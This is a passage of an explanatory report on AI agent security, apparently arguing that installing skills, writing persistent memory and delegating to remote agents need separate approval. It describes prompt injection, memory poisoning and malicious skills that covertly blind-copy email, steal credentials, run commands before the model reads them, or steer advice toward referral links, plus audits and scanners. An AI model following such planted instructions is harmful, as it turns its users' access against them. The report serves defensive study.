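# Skill installation, persistent memory writes and delegation to remote agents: the risks and the case for separate approval

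## Agents, tools and the three capabilities

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model produces only text, but the software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and returns the results to the model, which then picks the next step. Companies use agents to write code, operate web browsers and do office work. Many agents can also install packages of new instructions, keep notes that they read again weeks later, and hand work to agents that other organisations run. These three capabilities affect what an agent will do after the current task, or who does the work, which raises the question of whether a person should have to approve them separately from everything else the agent does.

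### The agent loop

A small firm that fits out shops might use an agent to handle the invoices that suppliers email to a shared address. The agent opens each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the supplier's record, enters it in the accounts and prepares the payment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses a similar workflow to distinguish agents from older software. A conventional program applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them, whereas an agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when something is missing.

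One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness, the software layer that connects the model to its instructions and tools, assembles the context. This is all the text the model will read on this turn: the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever earlier turns have added.
2. The model reads the context and writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its details. Here the call asks for the attachment on the timber supplier's latest email.
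3. The harness checks the call against whatever rules it has and runs it. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The harness adds the result, in this case the text of the invoice, to the context. The model reads the longer context and proposes its next call, and so on until it writes a final answer or the harness stops it.

Ordinary software runs the calls, so it can refuse one whatever the model has written. Text from outsiders reaches the model through the results. When a call returns a supplier's invoice, for example, the supplier's words enter the same context as the owner's.

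### Why the model confuses data with instructions

The model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Markers in the sequence show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give more weight to the developer's and user's parts. This training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in tool output, but it does not enforce the separation found in a well-written database program, where the program fixes the command in advance and the database treats whatever arrives later purely as values. According to OpenAI, retrieved documents and tool responses may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's instructions do.

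According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, keeps a partial separation because the model fills in typed fields and does not have to interpret free prose. The tools can still return prose, though, and for the invoice assistant they nearly always do.

An invoice is itself a request for the firm to pay a sum into an account by a date, so an assistant that ignored every sentence resembling an instruction could not do its job. It has to act on the payment terms but disregard an instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address, even though both are written in plain English in the same document.

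In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker only needs to get the agent to read the text, which anyone can do by, for example, emailing an invoice that the agent will process.

### How often injection succeeds

Published attack success rates for 2026 models range from zero to over 90%, depending on the model and at least as much on the test. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. They come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan that counts an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts works. *FrontierBreach*, a harder test by the security vendor PromptArmor, plants attacks modelled on real incidents in long office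 tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor gives its rates at k = 5, which usually means five attempts per case.

| Model | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | Office-task test, k = 5 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.4% (± 2.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7.6% (± 3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 10.0% (± 4.2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% (± 4.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 33.3% (± 6.7) |
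| Grok 4.5 | – | 91.4% (± 4.0) |

The office-task figures are more recent and cover Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their intervals are so wide that the order of closely ranked models means little. Both publishers also have a stake in their results, because Anthropic sells the model that did best on the first test and PromptArmor advertises the high success rates of its attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which succeeded Opus 5 in September, gives results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers. However, Opus 5.5 also refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests.

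An agent's setting can affect how often attacks succeed more than a change of model does. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's extra safeguards. With the safeguards on, the rate fell to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, a result that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports alongside OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. But Opus 5 gave way in a tenth of PromptArmor's cases, so the browser result may not hold in other settings.

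More training against attacks does not reliably help either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, who used two automated tools to attack a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The version trained on the larger set did worse against attacks it had not seen. The most effective attack hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version. The sample was small, and the rates reflect a stress test because the researchers chose tasks that simple attacks already broke, but the pattern held in three of their four set-ups. The researchers think this happened because the more productive tool kept rewording a few tricks.

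Their own method rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Stock attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a public test bed. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the weak spots. That gap matters to the shop-fitting firm because a patient attacker can send it as many emails as he likes. Schneier takes it as known that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but he grants that developers are getting much better at blocking particular cases.

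### Skills, memory and delegation

A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. Li and colleagues count several dozen agent products that have since adopted it. Users usually get skills from a registry, which is a public or private catalogue. Suppose the firm starts buying tiles from Portugal, and the assistant installs a skill for reading Portuguese tax invoices. The assistant will then process each of those invoices by following instructions that someone outside the firm wrote.

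Persistent memory is text or records that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Without it, an agent starts each session with only its standing instructions and the new request. The invoice assistant might store a note that the timber supplier bills once a month and that the owner wants to see any payment above £5,000 before it goes out. The next month, it reads the note and holds a £6,200 bill for her. If a supplier's email led it to store a false note about where to send the money, it would treat that note the same way. Security researchers call planting such a note memory poisoning.

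Delegation means passing a task to another agent, with the data and authority it needs. That agent may be remote, meaning that another party runs it or that it sits in another security domain. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets such agents find one another and exchange tasks. If a customs charge on the tiles looked wrong, the assistant could pass the dispute to a customs broker's agent, along with the invoice and permission to write to the port on the firm's behalf. The broker's agent would then act for the firm under instructions that the firm did not write and may never see.

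### Four ideas from computer security

A trust boundary is a point in a system where content or requests pass between parties that deserve different amounts of trust, and so should be checked. An email from a stranger crosses one when it reaches the firm's inbox. Once the email is in the model's context, only a marker in the text separates it from trusted content, so the firm needs another boundary later in the system. OpenAI advises security teams to trace the path from untrusted content to the action it might cause, and to find the independent limit between them.

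Least privilege is the rule that a person or program should have only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. The invoice assistant needs permission to read the inbox and draft payments, but not to release payments or add a new payee. Microsoft's advice on agent permissions describes how teams come to break this rule. A team gives an agent read-only access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than the job requires. Access to email, files or a ticketing system may look harmless on its own, but an agent with access to all three can combine data in ways nobody approved. Microsoft recommends a minimal standing role, with extra rights that the system grants for one workflow and withdraws when it ends.

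A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The tile supplier cannot log in to the firm's accounts, but the assistant can. If a sentence in an invoice causes the assistant to export the customer list, the supplier has used the assistant's access without stealing a password. Every permission check passes because the assistant has permission. A researcher at the security vendor Ox Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, points out that an agent already has the permissions it needs: "Attackers just have to convince it to use ..." Least privilege limits what a confused deputy can do, but the assistant needs some authority to be useful to the firm.

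A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files, networks and other programs code can reach. Some agents run outside one. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill file runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's programming interface but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code has since added optional isolation. A sandbox mainly protects against stray code and does little to stop a fraudulent payment made through a payment tool the firm deliberately gave the assistant.

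### Where step-up approval comes from

Step-up authentication is familiar from online banking. A customer logs in and checks a balance, then has to enter another code before paying someone new. The session is still valid, but the bank requires more proof for that request.

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023; RFC 9470) sets out a standard way of doing this for web services. Its example is a shop that requires a stronger login when a purchase exceeds some threshold. The shopping app sends the order with an access token, a credential it received when the user logged in. The shop's server determines that this login is too weak or too old for the request, so it refuses and returns a challenge that specifies acceptable login methods, a maximum number of seconds since the last login, or both. The app sends the user to a separate authorization server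 to log in again as required, then receives a new token that carries or points to a record of that login. The app repeats the order with the new token, and the shop accepts it.

Under the standard, each service decides which requests require a challenge. Bertocci and Campbell also note that users face frequent prompts if the stronger token is short-lived and the app uses it for routine work.

Step-up approval extends the idea to agents. RFC 9470 establishes who the user is and how recently they proved it, but an approval must also establish that the user agrees to the specific action. In an OpenAI example that involves no attacker, an invoice agent sees that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, a task nobody gave it. OpenAI wants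 sensitive actions like this to require a new grant or a stronger approval. Microsoft recommends step-up approvals for deleting or exporting data and for changing privileges.

### Actions that last

Paying the timber supplier makes a one-time change. The payment may be large, and the firm may never recover the money if it went to the wrong account, but the payment does not change how the assistant handles the next invoice. Installing the Portuguese tax skill changes how the assistant handles every later Portuguese invoice, even though the installation moves no money. A stored note similarly changes how the assistant handles any later task in which it retrieves the note. Delegating the customs dispute changes who acts for the firm, for as long as the broker's agent holds the task and the permission that came with it.

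A privileged action here is a tool call that changes the agent's later instructions, its authority, or who acts on the user's behalf. The definition does not depend on the size of the immediate effect, so it includes a one-line note written to memory but not a £50,000 payment. Correcting a supplier's bank details in the accounting system is one borderline case. It will redirect future payments, but it changes a business record that the assistant consults, not the assistant's own instructions.

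## How installing a skill gives outsiders control

Anyone can write a skill, so whoever wrote the shop-fitting firm's Portuguese tax skill could be an accountant sharing a good template or a criminal. In early 2026, criminals uploaded hundreds of skills to a single marketplace.

### From publication to execution

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with the skill's name and a short description, and the rest is instructions in plain prose. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

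Publishing a skill is easy. The Hacker News reported in February that ClawHub, the marketplace for the popular open-source personal agent OpenClaw, accepted uploads from anyone whose account on the code-hosting site GitHub was at least a week old. Two larger catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, mainly crawl public GitHub projects and list the skills they find. Neither catalogue vets these skills, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of malicious skills so far.

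Installing a skill usually means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. According to Anthropic, when a session starts, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. If a task seems to match a description, the model reads the full SKILL.md into its context. It then follows the instructions in that file, which can include opening other files or running scripts.

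The publisher writes the skill's description, which influences when the agent uses the skill. The description is also in the system prompt during every session, even if the agent never uses the skill. Because models give the system prompt more weight than tool output, a hostile instruction there is probably more likely to be followed than the same instruction in a supplier's email.

Scripts in the folder run with the agent's privileges, which are often the user's own. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Android malware, which has to get around the limits the phone places on each app.

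### Why a skill differs from a software package

Programmers have installed strangers' code from public registries for years, and attackers have planted malicious packages there for almost as long. Package installers ignore documentation, but an agent follows a skill's documentation, so an attacker can do harm without writing any code.

Liu and colleagues found a skill that offered to help with email but told the agent to blind-copy an outside address on messages to several recipients, without asking or telling the user. A conventional malware scanner would find only a text file about email. Another skill, which connected agents to the chat service Slack, banned the agent from using the tool it uses to ask the user questions. A third was a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations. The attacker had added three lines to the original 484, telling the agent to run a backup script.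 The script uploaded the user's files to an outside server, though someone skimming the instructions would have seen a sensible backup step.

Some skills benefit their publisher without stealing anything. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one on ClawHub that gave financial advice to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before each answer and always use the referral links in the list. The user saw what looked like expert advice, while the publisher could earn commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a user who read the skill on the day of installation could not have known what the agent would recommend a month later.

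Liu and colleagues found that 84.2% of the malicious elements in their confirmed cases were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in script files. They conclude that natural language is the main attack surface, which somewhat overstates the role of prose because SKILL.md can also contain commands. Techniques that work on the model's instructions made up 33.1% of the total. Most attackers combine prompt injection with malicious code. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study of ClawHub by the security firm Snyk, found malicious code in every confirmed malicious skill and prompt injection in 91%. The injected text can prepare the agent to accept code that a person would have rejected.

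### What malicious skills do

Most of them steal credentials. An agent is a good target because people give it the passwords and keys it needs for its work. One ClawHub skill fetched weather reports as advertised, but it also read OpenClaw's configuration file, which can hold keys to paid AI services, and sent the contents to a web address. The invoice assistant has access to the firm's mailbox and accounts, so a thief who copied its credentials could get into both without going through the assistant.

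Other skills let the attacker run programs on the user's machine. A calculator skill in Liu and colleagues' collection connected to an outside server, through which the attacker could send commands to the user's computer. Two skills for searching the prediction market Polymarket did the same. The malicious line was about 180 lines into working code and ran during an ordinary search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

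An attacker can also secretly change the agent's behaviour. Besides the blind-copying email skill, Liu and colleagues describe one that sent every request for Anthropic's models through the attacker's server. The server substituted another model and could read every prompt and document sent through it. Unit 42 found a skill that had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at its lowest price before passing any on to the agents.

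Removing the skill may not end the attack. Some early ClawHub skills that promised automatic updates registered a scheduled job on the user's computer, and according to Unit 42 the job kept the attacker connected after the user deleted the skill. A skill that writes to the agent's memory can also leave instructions there that remain after the skill is gone. Any stolen passwords still work until the user changes each one.

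### How 98,380 skills became 157

Liu and colleagues wanted a collection of skills that were certainly malicious, because earlier scans could not tell an attack from a careless mistake. In January 2026 they collected 25,187 skills from skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com. They then narrowed the 98,380 in three steps:

1. They searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords or text that overrides the user's instructions. Fixed search rules covered the scripts, and a language model helped with the prose. This left 4,287 candidates.
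2. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake keys, for up to 60 seconds at a time, and recorded its network traffic and file access. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake keys to an outside server.
3. Two of the researchers reviewed all 762 separately. They confirmed a skill only if both judged it at least probably malicious, and 157 passed. Most of the 605 others were legitimate tools that do alarming things for good reasons, such as password managers and programs for testing security.

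The 157 skills contained 632 "vulnerabilities", an average of about four each. In this study, the word means a single use of an attack technique. Thirteen of the 14 patterns appeared.

| Technique | Instances | Share of the 632 |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading and running outside code | 159 | 25.2% |
| Steering the agent's decisions | 119 | 18.8% |
| Collecting keys and passwords | 112 | 17.7% |
| Sending data to an outside server | 86 | 13.6% |
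| Overriding instructions or safety rules | 39 | 6.2% |
| Leaking the agent's context or other data | 35 | 5.5% |
| Seven others | 82 | 13.0% |

Liu and colleagues found features in 115 of the skills (73.2%) that a user could not have guessed from the description. Nearly half of these hidden features were connections to undocumented network addresses, 18.4% were triggers that activated under some condition, and 11.0% were disguised code. They therefore recommend comparing what a skill does with what its documentation describes. They expect this to catch more than a search for disguised code.

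One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%) and 58.5% of the vulnerabilities. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, and all contained the same 26 lines, including an assurance that the user's credentials would never leave the machine. The technique counts mostly reflect this publisher's skills, since 83 of them both collected credentials and downloaded outside code, compared with 5 of the other 72.

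Liu and colleagues divide attackers into "data thieves", whose skills download code, and "agent hijackers", whose skills override the agent's instructions. They count 110 skills of the first type and 16 of the second, with 8 doing both. But at least 75 of the 110 must have come from the publisher discussed above, so the sharp division partly reflects a template that one operation reused.

The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum, and the true number could be far higher. The researchers checked a tenth of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were real attacks that needed more than one session to unfold, which suggests about 80 such attacks among all 4,130. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within the 60-second runtime test. Much of that code may be harmless, but if all of it were hostile, about 4% of the skills in the two catalogues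 would be malicious, instead of the 0.16% that the study confirmed. The test looked for network connections, stolen keys, disguised code and raised privileges, so it would probably have missed a skill that only slanted the agent's advice.

The catalogues removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw became popular in January 2026, and within weeks attackers were publishing malicious skills on its marketplace, ClawHub. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first to 27 January, when someone published a trading bot for Polymarket. On 31 January seven accounts released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. The security firm Koi disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

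Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of the whole marketplace by the researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent, in which Yomtov checked each finding himself. The malicious skills included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 with names close to ClawHub's, which would catch people who mistyped it. Seventeen were advertised as connecting an agent to Google's email, calendar and documents, which a small firm might well want.

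Almost all of the malicious skills used the same trick. Each came with long, professional-looking instructions, which Antiy thinks an AI probably wrote. A section on prerequisites said that the skill would not work until the user had installed a helper program. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not scan. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal, which installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to other computers.

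The fake prerequisite can fool a person or an agent. Antiy emphasises the risk to people, because OpenClaw's users are often engineers who install extra components without hesitation. When the user pastes the command, the malware never passes through the agent's tool calls, so a check on those calls would not detect it. Unit 42 found two similar skills in May whose instructions directed the agent itself to the page with the command.

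Reports of the campaign give very different totals because they count different things. Koi first found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub, and 335 of the 341 belonged to ClawHavoc. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages from all campaigns in ClawHub's historical repository up to 5 February, including some the marketplace had already removed and others that arrived after Koi's audit. Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184. By 16 February Koi's count had reached 824, and ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

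All three totals include many near-copies. Koi's list includes dozens of YouTube summarisers and wallet trackers whose names differ only in a random suffix. The totals count uploads, and the number of separate attacks was much smaller.

### How common malicious skills are

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to 11.9% in the main audits. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of ClawHub listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, classed 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) as likely malicious.

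| Audit | Source of the skills | Examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two GitHub indexes, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, historical copy to 3 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Koi, first audit | ClawHub, about 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |

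The low figure comes from skills that Liu and colleagues collected in January, before Koi's audit, from indexes of GitHub projects. ClawHub, by contrast, took direct uploads and was under attack when Koi audited it. Liu and colleagues also counted a skill only if they saw it misbehave. The share they found may have changed since, because a later crawl found 12.6 times as many skills.

Koi and the Snyk team examined the same marketplace within days of each other, so the gap between 1.9% and 11.9% needs another explanation. The Snyk team's 76 cases are only those it had time to confirm by hand. Its scanner had flagged 534 skills, or 13.4%, for at least one critical problem, and 10.9% for suspicious downloads, the method ClawHavoc used. Those rates are close to Koi's. Koi could also confirm copies quickly once it knew the campaign's pattern. Its 11.9% is therefore probably the better estimate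 for ClawHub that week, but it describes one marketplace during a burst of uploads. Unit 42 cites a higher figure from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed.

In Snyk's study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a security issue of some kind in 1,467 skills, or 36.82%, but most of these are flawed rather than malicious. A flawed skill might print a password on the screen or read public web pages where an attacker could hide instructions. Snyk (2026) blurred this distinction with a blog headline about "Prompt Injection in 36%" and 1,467 malicious payloads. In the technical report, the scanner detected prompt injection in only 2.6% of ClawHub skills.

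Flawed skills can still be dangerous. Moltbook, a site with 1.5 million users by Snyk's figure, offered a skill that fetched new instructions from the site every few hours. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the site's operator, or anyone who took over its server, could have redirected every agent with the skill, though they do not accuse the site of an attack.

None of these percentages is a user's chance of installing a malicious skill. Snyk's blog post tells readers that a skill they installed in the past month has a 13% chance of a critical flaw, but that would be true only if people picked skills at random. Most people probably choose popular ones, and the scanner found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on another catalogue, skills.sh, though it flagged up to 9% of them for lesser risks. Hundreds of copies of one malicious skill can also raise a marketplace's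 percentage greatly while attracting few users.

Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one account still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts, and a download does not prove that an agent ran the skill. The audits show that attackers could publish malicious skills in large numbers, but it is much less clear how many people they harmed. ClawHub has since added automatic scanning, but Unit 42 still found five harmful skills between February and May that the scanning had not blocked.

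### Skills that arrive without an install command

A user can acquire a skill without visiting a marketplace. Claude Code projects can include skills in a hidden folder, and these skills load after the developer copies the project and agrees to trust it. Datadog Security Labs (2026), in *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context*, warn that a developer who checks only the personal skills folder will miss project skills.

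A user who checks only the top level of the project can still miss skills. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the Claude Code manual, skills in a subfolder load the first time the agent reads or edits a file there, and they stay available for the rest of the session. Skills can also load from a directory outside the project that the user adds for reference. A project's skill can also replace a built-in command. If a project contains a skill called "code-review", a user who types the command for Claude Code's own review gets the project's version.

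According to Anthropic, Claude Code also watches skill folders for changes so that authors can edit a skill during a session. With this feature, often called hot reload, a program that can write to one of those folders can change the agent's instructions while the agent is working, and an approval step tied to an install command would not run.

Some of a skill's commands run before the model has read it. Claude Code lets authors include commands whose output becomes part of the instructions, for example to insert a list of recent code changes. Datadog tested this, starting with a public skill that offered to rank Claude Code users and sent each user's GitHub access token to its website, which Datadog consider theft. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the problem and refused to run the skill. Datadog then moved the theft into the commands that run first and had the token sent to a destination they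 controlled. The model again wrote that it would not run the skill, but the token had already been sent. In later tests, Opus 4.7 ran the skill without noticing the theft. Organisations can turn these commands off in Claude Code's central settings.

A project's configuration files can do similar damage even when no skill is installed. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security firm Check Point found in Claude Code. Anthropic has fixed all three. In each case, the attacker only had to put a settings file in a project and wait for someone to open it.

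CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw in how Claude Code started MCP servers, the programs that connect it to outside tools. Claude Code was supposed to ask the user before starting the servers that a project listed, but the project's own settings could approve them in advance. The researchers' test command ran before the user could read the question. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 8.7 out of 10. Check Point reported it on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September by making the servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings.

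The two related flaws also depended on when Claude Code asked the user for approval. One let a project run commands at the start of a session, after the user had agreed to trust the project but without the separate confirmation that Claude Code normally requires for commands. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning. The other sent the user's Anthropic access key to a server the attacker chose before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic now delays all network requests until the user has answered the trust question. These fixes make that question more reliable but also more important, because a single yes can cover the project's settings as well as its code.

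Agents also write skills for themselves. When a user asks Claude Code to verify a change to a program, the agent may first have to work out how to build and start the program. It then saves the steps that worked as a skill in the project, and later sessions follow them. If the saved skill is at the top level of the project, it replaces Anthropic's verification skill. Recent versions of Claude Code also tell the agent to run it before each commit, unless the commit changes only tests or documentation.

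This saves the agent from solving the same problem twice, but the project's files influence what it writes down. A hostile line in the setup notes could end up in the saved skill, and colleagues would receive that skill with their next copy of the project. The audits of public catalogues cannot measure how often this happens, because such a skill may never be listed in one.

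## What skill checks catch before and after installation

Some registries scan each skill and show the result on its page. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), ClawHub uses its own scanner as well as one from NVIDIA and one from Tencent. A firm can also run a scanner itself, and would have to for skills that arrive inside a project or that its agent writes.

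A scanner's detection rate is the share of malicious skills it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. Judging a scanner requires both rates, because one that flagged every skill would have a perfect detection rate.

### Pattern matching

The simplest scanners search a skill's files for suspicious patterns, such as the path to a password file or a command that downloads and runs a program. More elaborate ones trace whether data from a password file could reach the network. Both are forms of static analysis, meaning the scanner never runs the skill. The analysis usually takes seconds, and a reviewer can see which rule the skill triggered.

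Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, built a scanner that combines five tests into one risk score. It looks for dangerous keywords, statistically odd text that may be encoded, code that sends secrets over the network, unusual combinations of code libraries, and code that does more than the skill declares. They tested it on 2,000 real skills, which they treated as benign, and 266 malicious ones they made, mostly by planting an attack in a real skill. The scanner caught 62.4% of the malicious skills. The reported precision implies that it also flagged about 4.8% of the benign ones.

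| Attack type | Skills tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 28 | 92.9% |
| Code concealed in other content | 28 | 92.9% |
| Dangerous commands in plain text | 29 | 82.8% |
| Backdoors that survive a restart | 11 | 63.6% |
| Encoded code | 29 | 44.8% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 41.7% |
| Scripts fetched from elsewhere | 29 | 27.6% |
| Destroying the user's files | 11 | 0% |

Some of these groups are very small, but the zero result has a plausible explanation. A skill that deletes someone's work uses the same commands as one that clears temporary files, so a rule against them would flag many legitimate skills. Prompt injection in plain prose gives the scanner no code to match, and the cases it did catch contained blocks of code.

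Broader detection rules catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills drawn from seven datasets. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner blocked none of the benign skills but only 7.4% of the malicious ones. Another rule-based scanner, skillscan-security, caught 85.1% of the malicious skills it could process but also blocked half of the benign ones.

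### Review by a language model

A language model can read a skill's instructions and scripts together and judge whether they fit the advertised task. When Yang and colleagues switched on language-model analysis in Cisco's scanner, detection rose from 36.1% to between 88% and 95%, depending on the model. False positives rose from 12.0% to about 17%.

The largest test of these tools is *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). It includes 3,944 malicious skills, of which 703 were real ones from ClawHub and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. A language model generated the other 3,214 to cover 108 combinations of attack method, harmful behaviour and hiding place. The researchers ran each generated skill with an agent in a sandbox and kept it only if the attack had its intended effect or, for prompt injection, if the agent recognised and refused it. The benign set is 4,000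 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills.

The middle columns below give detection rates for the generated skills. In a mixed attack, the written instructions prepare something that a script then uses.

| Scanner | Malicious code | Prompt injection | Mixed | All malicious skills | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 92.7% | 36.6% |
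| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 35.6% | 9.6% |

Sentry's scanner scored 97.6% on prompt injection in the results of *MalSkillBench*, although the paper's abstract says the strongest scanner collapses there. The other scanners' scores did drop, and they were lowest on skills that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers. Tencent's scanner caught 35.8% of these and Cisco's 32.1%. Legitimate skills also tell the agent what role to play and how to answer, so the reviewer has to decide whether those instructions serve the user. The financial-advice skill with referral links that Unit 42 found on ClawHub poses this problem.

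A scanner's detection rate can depend heavily on which malicious skills it is tested on. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines, caught 21.6% of the full set but 87.9% of the 703 real skills. Two accounts had published 81% of the real ones, and most used the fake-prerequisite trick known from ClawHavoc. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. Its October 2026 analysis covered 35,878 skills, but scanning more skills does not expose attacks that the scanning method cannot recognise.

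Models also make mistakes that rules do not. In Yang and colleagues' test, Tencent's scanner missed malicious skills 412 times across three models. In 324 of those cases, it detected something suspicious but then dismissed it during its own review. False alarms most often came from access to passwords, settings or other local data. One scanner blocked a skill for a phone-call service because it sent its access key to the company that had issued it, which is how customers normally log in.

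A more expensive model did not always help. The best performer was skill-vetter, a set of written instructions that guides a coding agent through a review. With the small open model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of benign ones, at an estimated tenth of a cent per skill. With GPT-5.4, it caught 94.6% of malicious skills but blocked 30.8% of benign ones, and each review cost about 50 cents. Stronger models than GPT-5.4 were available by the time the study appeared and may judge better.

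Some designs use conventional analysis to collect evidence before a model judges it. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a troubleshooting skill whose instructions call for a diagnostic bundle. A settings file adds the user's cloud password to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file looks reasonable alone, so the researchers' tool links the sensitive operations across the files and has a model assess the whole chain. On 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, the tool caught 92% with 5% false positives. Without the model's judgement, false positives reached 49%. Wang and colleagues do not break detection down by attack type, but they report that the tool mainly missed skills with little explicit evidence, such as documentation that sent users to an outside download.

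Firms that cannot send private code to an outside service can use smaller models on their own machines to review skills. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) built such a reviewer in *SKILLLITE* and measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. The reviewer scored 0.905 on *MalSkillBench* but 0.807 on a benchmark built around the real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues collected. It does not cover behaviour that appears only when a skill runs.

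### Running the skill in a sandbox

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that most malicious skills could get past scanners that inspect only files if the attacker disguised them without changing what they did. The paper's alternative, SkillDetonate, runs the skill and monitors its effects. This can expose a skill whose files look innocent because, to steal a password, for example, the skill still has to read it and send it somewhere.

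SkillDetonate works as follows:

1. It gives the skill to an agent inside an isolated container and records which files the agent and its programs open, which programs they start and which network addresses they contact.
2. If anything tries to read a sensitive file, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker in place of the real contents. It then follows the marker through the model's context and tracks the data through other programs, even if one of them compresses or encrypts it.
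3. If the skill writes new instructions for itself during the run, SkillDetonate has the agent carry those out as well.
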